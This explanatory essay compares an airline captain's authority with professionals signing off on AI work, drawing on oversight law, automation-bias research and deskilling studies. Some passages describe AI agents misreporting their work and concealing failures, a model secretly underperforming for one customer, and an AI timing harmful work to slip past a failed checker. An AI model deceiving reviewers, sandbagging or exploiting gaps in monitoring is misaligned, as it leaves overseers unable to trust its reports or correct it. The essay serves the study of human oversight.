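Level 3 exists only in draft guidance, which EASA released for comment in June 2026. It covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA told the regulators at the conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override. It also gave them questions to put to companies seeking approval for AI, including who remains responsible for a decision when the automation is advanced. EASA did not suggest an answer to that question.

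## Professional sign-off on AI compared with command of an aircraft

Outside aviation, employers and lawmakers have mostly answered EASA's question as aviation law does for autopilots, by keeping a person responsible. Doctors, engineers, lawyers and software reviewers who sign off on AI work formally approve it and accept responsibility for it. Their position resembles a captain's, and some of the people who shaped it were thinking of pilots.

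### Who borrowed the cockpit model

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024) is the clearest example of borrowing from aviation. Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, wrote the article for Communications of the ACM. They wanted the AI to play a well-defined supporting role while the human "pilot" made the critical decisions and kept final responsibility. They also drew on aviation's warnings about lapses in vigilance, humans having to take control suddenly, lost skills and misplaced trust.

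One of their examples is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a runway at Tenerife, which happened partly because junior crew on one of them were reluctant to challenge their captain. An AI that tends to agree with its user has a similar weakness. In medicine, Ong and colleagues also use the co-pilot metaphor, urging doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that a human overseer can spot anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

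Neither article applies to these systems yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes only provided more time.

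Aviation law gives authority and responsibility to the same person, the pilot in command. The AI Act instead places its duties on the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it. These articles give the individual overseer powers but no personal liability, so a doctor's or lawyer's responsibility comes from the rules of their profession.

Microsoft went further in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it completed the task (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

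A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked companies to assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised. He wrote that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Under the draft code, models are trained to accept shutdown, while Nadella wanted controls outside the model that work whether or not it complies. An autopilot's disconnect button is closer to Nadella's version because it does not depend on the autopilot working correctly.

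### Critics of the human overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. He also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff for the results. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they could use an algorithm.

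Aviation comes closer than most fields to meeting Green's demand, because manufacturers use simulators to test how pilots respond to failures. These tests can mislead when they leave out the alarms a real crew would face, as happened with the 737 MAX.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several traditions, including aviation. It notes that today's users of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, want the task finished but must also approve each risky step, judge whether it was right and foresee what could go wrong. After many requests for permission, people stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

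Mitchell and colleagues mainly collect other people's findings, and some of the evidence on AI agents comes from users' own accounts. But that evidence matches what researchers found in cockpits. Software companies have an extra reason to worry, because they may give one tired developer both of the jobs that an airline splits between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors.

### Eight conditions for meaningful command

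A captain's authority is useful only under certain conditions. The table compares these conditions with the usual situation of someone who signs off on AI work.

| Condition | Airline captain | Professional signing off on AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of error | Several instruments, a second pilot and often the view outside | Strong for a legal citation, weak for a subtle flaw in a design |
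| Time to act | Seconds or minutes in an emergency | Often hours or days, but very little with a fast-moving agent |
| An override that works | Disconnect controls that regulators require and test | Refusing to sign is easy, while stopping a running agent may not be |
| Knowledge of how the machine fails | Manuals, training on one aircraft type and rehearsed failures | Mostly general warnings that AI makes mistakes |
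| Certified failure rates | Limits for equipment faults, but not for software design errors | Usually none |
| Licensing | A licence, a type rating and regular checks | Common for doctors, lawyers and some engineers, rare for software reviewers |
| Shared physical risk | On board the aircraft | Almost never |
| Accident investigation | Independent agencies, flight recorders and confidential reports | Mostly lawsuits, disciplinary cases and companies' own reports |

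Lawyers often have excellent evidence against which to check an AI's work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with a legal database could have found the problem in minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, so they are responsible for the checking as well as the result.

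Doctors who review an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks suspicious areas on a head scan and estimates the probability of bleeding. A radiologist reviews the result, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. The first radiologist's opinion is less independent if they see the software's answer before forming their own, since people tend to agree with a suggestion they see first.

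Software reviewers usually rely on automated tests. Experienced developers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes them, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. If the same AI wrote the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. The guidance bars at Strasbourg had the same defect as a check on the autopilot, because they followed the same wrong target.

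The signatory's biggest advantage over a captain is having more time. An engineer can put a drawing aside and recalculate the loads the next day, whereas the Air France crew had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning. But that advantage can be lost if an employer sends more work than anyone can read, or if an AI agent produces intermediate steps faster than a person can review them.

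Refusing to sign is a dependable override as long as nothing happens without the signature. Stopping an agent in the middle of a job is more complicated. If it has moved half the records from one database to another, shutting it down may leave both unusable. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar problem because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled their electric trim. This is why Article 14's requirement for a safe state matters, and why a stop button also needs testing at moments when an interruption could cause harm.

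Professionals who sign off on AI work are less able than pilots to learn how their system fails. Airline pilots train on a particular aircraft type and fly it for years, while a professional may find that the supplier has replaced the AI model since last month. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) warns that no amount of theory will let pilots follow the reasoning of some AI systems unless designers add explanations. Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but Nadella pointed out that companies can't do this with today's models.

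Aviation's development rules are a better comparison for AI certification than its numerical limits on catastrophic failures. Those limits cover broken equipment, while a wrong answer from a working AI model is more like a software design error. Certification looks like the widest gap between the two fields only when judged by those limits, since no regulator has set a limit of one catastrophic error per billion uses of a chatbot. Europe's equivalent of the development rules for AI is unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

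Licences for doctors, lawyers and engineers cover the profession but not the AI system, so these professionals have nothing like a pilot's type rating. US engineering laws generally allow a licensed engineer to seal only work done under his or her direct supervision, a condition that pilots do not face. It is debatable whether reading an AI's finished design meets that standard. Software reviewers usually hold no licence that could be revoked.

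Sharing the danger gives a captain a strong reason to be careful, but not the ability to diagnose a fault. The pilots of Air France 447 presumably wanted to live, yet they failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. People who sign off on AI systems may have motive enough in the risk to their licence, reputation or job, but the abilities they lack are a more serious problem.

Accident investigation may be the hardest condition to reproduce. US aviation has independent investigators and a reporting system, set up by NASA and the FAA, that with a few exceptions protects pilots from penalties for mistakes they report. The reports are a steady source of information about errors that hurt nobody. A reviewer who admits to approving a change without reading it usually has no such protection. Nadella wants a tamper-proof, readable record of each significant action by a model, and prompt disclosure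 to the people a failure affects. The record would be something like a flight recorder, but companies would still be investigating themselves.

A professional who signs off on AI work has more time than a captain and can refuse more easily, but knows less about how the system fails and learns less from other people's accidents. A lawyer checking citations has most of what effective command requires, while a developer approving hundreds of changes to an unfamiliar program has much less.

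### Errors that appear late, or only to an expert

A captain can usually see the results of the automation's work immediately. If the aircraft descends too fast, the altitude and speed displays show it, even if the crew misreads them. Professional work often provides no such feedback. A flaw in a contract may cause no harm until the parties have a dispute years later. A security hole can go unnoticed in a program until an attacker finds it, by which time thousands of other changes depend on the faulty code.

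Aircraft can have hidden errors too, such as the software flaw behind the injuries on Qantas 72, but nobody expected the captain to find that flaw. Professional sign-off tends to combine the designer's duties with the captain's, because whoever approves the work also answers for its hidden faults.

Some errors are visible only to someone as capable as the AI that made them. The difficulty of monitoring such a machine varies greatly with the task, although Bainbridge thought it was an impossible job. It is much easier to confirm that a court decision exists than to find every relevant decision, and easier to check that a bridge design meets a load limit than to think of a load everybody forgot. A signatory who is less able than the AI can still make the easier checks, but may read carefully and still miss an omission because they do not know what to look for.

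If the NTSB's test for captains who rely on a colleague's work were applied to professionals who sign off on AI output, a professional who could not have detected an error and had no reason to suspect one would have a good argument for leniency. But if the professional could not have detected the error, the signature gave the client little protection. An employer that tells clients its reviewer can catch such errors when it sells the work can't consistently argue, if it is sued, that the reviewer was unable to catch them.

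Gaube and colleagues suggest spreading oversight over several levels. One person reviews individual outputs, developers study the system's performance over many tasks, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. This arrangement suits errors that show up late, because developers can wait for results and look for patterns. No one person's sign-off can cover everything, which is closer to how aviation divides responsibility in practice than the phrase "final authority" implies.

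### Work that conceals its own faults

An autopilot can mislead a crew unintentionally. It may mask the effects of ice on the wings by correcting for them, or remain in a mode the pilots have forgotten. An AI model can produce poor work along with a misleading account of it.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents sometimes misstate the reasons for their actions and write reports that conceal failures. A professional who relies on an agent's own summary may therefore approve work the agent never finished.

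A model could also do worse work for some purposes than for others without disclosing it. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hard coding tasks when told they are for one customer, but 12 per cent when told the same tasks are for another.

A reviewer would probably miss the gap, because both scores are low and any single failure would look like the normal result of a hard task. To see the difference, somebody would have to run comparable tasks under both descriptions and add up the results, and a professional who signs off on one piece of work has no such comparison.

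Several aviation safeguards assume that instruments may fail but will not deceive. A flight recorder stores what the sensors measured, and a crew can treat a warning as either correct or caused by a fault. If an AI model's explanation may be misleading, the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the model. Two of Nadella's principles are that no model should check its own work and that audits should not depend on the model under review. He also called transparent reasoning "non-negotiable", but said it was not enough because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful (Constantin).

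A second AI model can supply some of that evidence if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Any company that uses AI at scale can also compare two descriptions of the same job, but a lawyer working alone can hardly do so.

### Why an honest reviewer comes under pressure to approve

Frequent false alarms discourage people from using their authority, even when the AI is honest and the reviewer is competent. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes to a program and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful changes and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the rest will stop 5 harmful changes and about 50 harmless ones.

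| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sound changes | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| Total | About 55 | About 945 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of about 55 stops, or one in eleven, are right, so the reviewer's colleagues see someone who keeps holding up good work. After each wrong stop, someone who has to explain or redo a change that was fine complains immediately. The five harmful changes that get through may cause trouble months later, when nobody remembers who approved them.

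The reviewer looks even worse if a manager measures accuracy. Someone who approved everything without reading it would make the right decision on 990 of the 1,000 changes, or 99 per cent. The conscientious reviewer would get about 945 right, or just under 95 per cent, despite stopping five harmful changes that the other would approve.

The reviewer makes about ten wrong stops for each harmful change caught. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the review is therefore worthwhile if letting a harmful change through does more than ten times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That is probably true for changes to a payment system or a hospital's drug records, but probably not for a change to the colour of a button.

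Improving the AI makes the pressure worse. If only one change in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer is as accurate as before, they would have to read 2,000 changes on average to catch one harmful one, and would wrongly stop about 100 others. Most people would start to doubt their own judgement well before then.

Early ground proximity systems also gave pilots many false alarms, and engineers responded partly by making the alarms more accurate. An employer can make reviewers more accurate by giving them better evidence. If the reviewer in the example still caught half the harmful changes but wrongly stopped only 0.5 per cent of the sound ones, about half of the stops would be right. An employer can also make stops less disruptive, for instance by having them trigger a second look instead of a rejection, and judge reviewers by the harm they prevent as well as the work they delay.

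### When the AI is better than the person who signs

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* acknowledges that machines may be more accurate than people at some predictive and diagnostic tasks, and that human oversight does not always improve the result. It still favors keeping a human in charge so that somebody is accountable. This leaves open what the accountable person should do when they disagree with a more accurate machine.

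Overriding an AI can add errors when the AI is more accurate than the professional. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, a professional does so 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 59 times, and the AI will be right in about 50 of those cases. A professional who overrides the AI at every disagreement will make about 50 errors, compared with 10 if they accepted every answer. In medicine, those 40 extra mistakes are a strong argument against giving the doctor the final say.

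An experiment with a simulated delivery drone supports the same conclusion. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people resolve ten emergencies with help from an AI. Depending on the group, the AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with a single option made the best decisions. Those with two options did no better than those with six, so accuracy improved only when the person no longer had a real choice.

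People with one option also felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the last emergency, where every available action failed. They could formally reject the AI's choice, but did so only about 3 per cent of the time, and doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and think it should not count as human oversight under the AI Act. The participants were not trained drone operators, and nothing real was at stake. The AI's advice was also perfect until the last emergency, which favoured the group with no choice. Still, if an employer leaves a professional nothing to do but approve, the signature loses most of its purpose. The arrangement may also create a moral crumple zone, where the professional takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

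Professionals should also keep the power to override the AI, for several good reasons. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time overall can still be usually wrong about one type of patient or contract. The professional may know something the AI does not, such as what a client wants or that a scan belongs to someone else. An attacker may have tampered with the system. In these situations the AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to the case at hand, and a person without the power to refuse could not prevent a mistake.

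The same arithmetic supports keeping an independent opinion. The 59 disagreements in the example contain nine or ten of the AI's ten errors. If each disagreement leads to a further check, rather than automatic acceptance of either answer, a person less accurate than the AI can help find nearly all of its mistakes. This works only if the professional reaches a view before seeing the AI's answer, and if the two do not find the same cases hard. In practice the same cases will often be hard for both, so the real benefit would be smaller.

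The risk of an override therefore depends on whether it stops the AI or replaces its answer. Pausing an AI's prescription to ask another doctor usually causes a short delay, while substituting a different drug when one's own judgement is weaker than the AI's can kill the patient. In an emergency a delay can be as dangerous as a wrong answer, so even a doctor who only stops the AI needs to consider what happens next.

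Aviation set a similar limit after Überlingen, and a pilot now needs a specific safety reason to disregard the collision-avoidance computer. A hospital could likewise let a doctor override a proven system only for a stated reason, such as information the system lacked. But the aviation rule covers one narrow task, using equipment that regulators have tested and crews have trained with, and it is strict mainly because two aircraft must coordinate. Before limiting its professionals' right to override an AI, an employer should have to show that the AI does better than they do on the same task and the same kinds of cases.

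## Keeping human reviewers able to check AI work

A reviewer with the authority to overrule an AI also needs the skill to know when to do so. Airline pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more accurately than those who had not, so doctors and programmers who delegate work to AI might lose skill in the same way. The evidence on doctors and programmers is newer and mixed.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

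In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to this rate when the software was off. Four Polish centres installed it in late 2021 for a trial, and then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation so the doctors could get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

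Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. In examinations done with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still lower than before they began using it.

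Heavier workloads might also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The fall was also concentrated among the five women doctors, whose rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

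*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published objections, including that two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per examination is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because it fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is more persuasive because the doctors found them about as often as before.

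The doctors also still did almost half of their examinations without AI. With that much practice and an average of 27 years' experience, they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on the software left doctors less motivated and less focused without it.

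Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
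|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. It did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The effect in Poland may therefore have been temporary. An average over the whole last phase could hide a short dip in performance, but a short dip would still matter to a patient examined on the day the software fails.

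In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but cautioned that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask a loss of skill from using AI. Hospitals therefore have good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but not to assume that their performance is falling.

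### Learning with AI at hand

The Polish doctors had learned their skills before AI arrived. Bainbridge worried that the next generation of plant operators would never acquire their predecessors' skills, and the same worry applies to people who work with AI from the start.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a code library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. It had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

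Results varied with how people used the AI. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people learned in about an hour and did not test whether they lose skills over years.

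Other experiments have found similar short-term effects. In a reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to AI solved 76 per cent of the problems, compared with 89 per cent for people who never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles later did worse without it, although people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

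The design of an AI tool can affect how well people work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help left students worse at working alone. A version designed to guide their learning largely avoided this harm.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people scored higher in a game while they had AI, and afterwards did not do significantly worse than people who had never had it. However, they rated their own unaided success more highly. People who scored well with the AI also tended to score somewhat worse without it, so an employer cannot judge a reviewer's own skill from results achieved with AI.

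None of these experiments followed professionals over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover far more people but do not show what they have learned.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that checks work for one kind of error, using an automated checker that sometimes stops working and staff who can find the error themselves. The staff's skill, which Gan and Gan call verification capacity, shrinks by 15 per cent each period unless practice or training replaces what is lost. Practice and training both cost money, and practice means giving staff work that the AI could have done faster.

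Each source of evidence adds to a total. In the model's units, an untrained person contributes 0.25, the checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16 depending on its quality, and the staff add whatever skill the organisation has maintained. The square root of the total measures how clearly faulty work stands out from sound work. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is:

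Φ(√total − 1.645)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and 5 per cent of the curve lies above 1.645.

The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its costs, including the harm from missed errors. The results below assume the checker has been working for a long time before it fails.

| Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation maintains | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
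|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the total is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16, or 16.73. Its square root is 4.09, and reviewers catch 99.3 per cent of errors. When the checker fails, the total drops to 0.73 and its square root to 0.85, so reviewers catch 21.5 per cent. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6 per cent.

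The organisation maintains so little skill because extra evidence has diminishing returns. When the checker already finds nearly every error, more human skill is useful mainly while the checker is down, which in this example is a fifth of the time. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so carelessness does not explain its choice. In the long run it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent.

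Liability affects how much skill an organisation maintains. If an organisation with the middle checker bore only 30 per cent of the harm, it would catch 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 per cent. Even full liability does not guarantee a minimum level of detection, so an organisation that wants one has to set it separately.

All these figures come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The studies of doctors found no decline close to the model's drop from 99.3 to 21.5 per cent. The model also assumes that the staff's skill adds evidence the checker does not supply, and that practice maintains that skill.

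### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation could plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails, but training takes time to work. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that the organisation needs a skill level of 1, that staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and that new training first raises skill four periods after the failure. Existing skill therefore has to meet that need during the period of the failure and the next three.

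An organisation that starts with exactly 1 has 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have at least 1 at the end, it must start with S such that:

S × 0.9³ ≥ 1, so S ≥ 1/0.9³ = 1.372

The organisation needs 37 per cent more skill on the day of the failure than the task requires. If training took eight periods to have an effect, it would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the skill the task requires. It would need a smaller reserve if some trainees were already due to qualify, or if staff regained skill by checking work by hand during the interruption.

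### Cockpit checks for reviewers

The EU AI Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how to maintain their competence. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and protecting their practice. Employers could also adapt the more detailed methods used in aviation and nuclear power.

The simplest method is to have reviewers check a fixed share of the work without AI. If an unaided check takes twice as long, doing one item in twenty this way adds 5 per cent to reviewing time. The AI can check the same items afterwards, so quality need not fall. Gan and Gan would set the amount of unaided practice by the share of errors reviewers must be able to catch, rather than by hours. Practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they often worked without AI.

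An employer can test whether practice is working by planting known errors in work it has already verified. It should remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out. For AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test. Reviewers should also be given work without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The results show only how well reviewers find the kinds of error the employer thought to plant.

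In a closer equivalent of a simulator session, reviewers would work on unfamiliar cases with the checker turned off, for as long as help would take to arrive. Unfamiliar cases matter because a checker may fail when the work has changed into something it cannot handle.

These tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. Some programming contests address this by banning AI and supervising entrants in person. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, linked 10,419 users of an open practice site to the entry lists of two such contests. The results suggest that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. On the open site, both groups could submit equally good work.

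A test matters more if failing it has consequences. Airlines ground captains who fail a proficiency check, and an employer could similarly require a second signature on work approved by reviewers who fail. The rule would need to allow for bad luck, because a reviewer who catches 75 per cent of errors on average has about a one in five chance of finding fewer than 14 out of 20. Requiring two failures before the rule applies would cut that to about one in twenty.

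Between tests, an employer can record how often reviewers disagree with the AI, if reviewers write down their own view before seeing its answer. A rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking, and planted errors would help distinguish the two. Managers should be careful how they use these records, because reviewers might stop disagreeing if each disagreement counted against them, much as some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear showing up in flight data.

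### What the practice costs

Checking everything by hand is a poor use of reviewers' time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. An employer could make unaided practice more bearable by choosing cases that require judgement.

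In medicine, turning AI off so that doctors can practise without it may harm some patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, so they would miss some without it. Hospitals could test these doctors on recorded examinations instead. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so turning it off would probably do their patients little harm.

Gan and Gan use their model to estimate the cost of requiring an organisation to always be able to catch at least half of all errors if its checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, the requirement adds no cost because the organisation already maintains enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15 per cent to the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors.

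Reviewers can also be stricter during an interruption. If the organisation with the best checker let its reviewers wrongly reject 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5, without being more skilled. This would delay a lot of work, which may be acceptable for a day but not for a month.

### Would a second AI be a better backup?

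An employer might get more protection by buying a second AI checker than by keeping human reviewers in practice, because the AI could check far more work and would not get bored.

The model gives this objection considerable support. To catch 90 per cent of errors during an interruption, the organisation with the middle checker would need a skill level of 8.31, more than three times what it maintains. A backup as good as the checker that failed would contribute 6.25, so the staff would need to supply only 2.06, less than they already have. With a backup as good as the best checker, the organisation could meet the target without trained staff.

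But the backup has to keep running when the first checker stops. Two AIs that rely on the same supplier or data centre could fail at the same time. The backup also has to catch errors that the first checker misses while appearing to work. If each misses 5 per cent of errors independently, one error in 400 will get past both. But if the second misses half of the errors that get past the first, one in 40 will get past both. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second model could also make the same mistake if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

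An employer can measure how much the two AIs' failures overlap by giving both the same planted errors. If they fail on different cases, the second AI is probably a better backup for routine errors than a large staff who rarely practise. The employer would still need some skilled people to decide which answers are correct in these tests and to settle disagreements between the AIs. A small group that regularly works unaided and is often tested could do this better than a large staff who approve whatever they see.

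A backup matters even more if the AI doing the work might be trying to get something harmful approved. Gan and Gan note that a strategic attacker would act just after the checker failed, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 per cent of errors. The safest response may be to stop approving work until a reliable checker is available. An airline captain cannot pause a flight, but most organisations can hold back a software update or a contract for a day.
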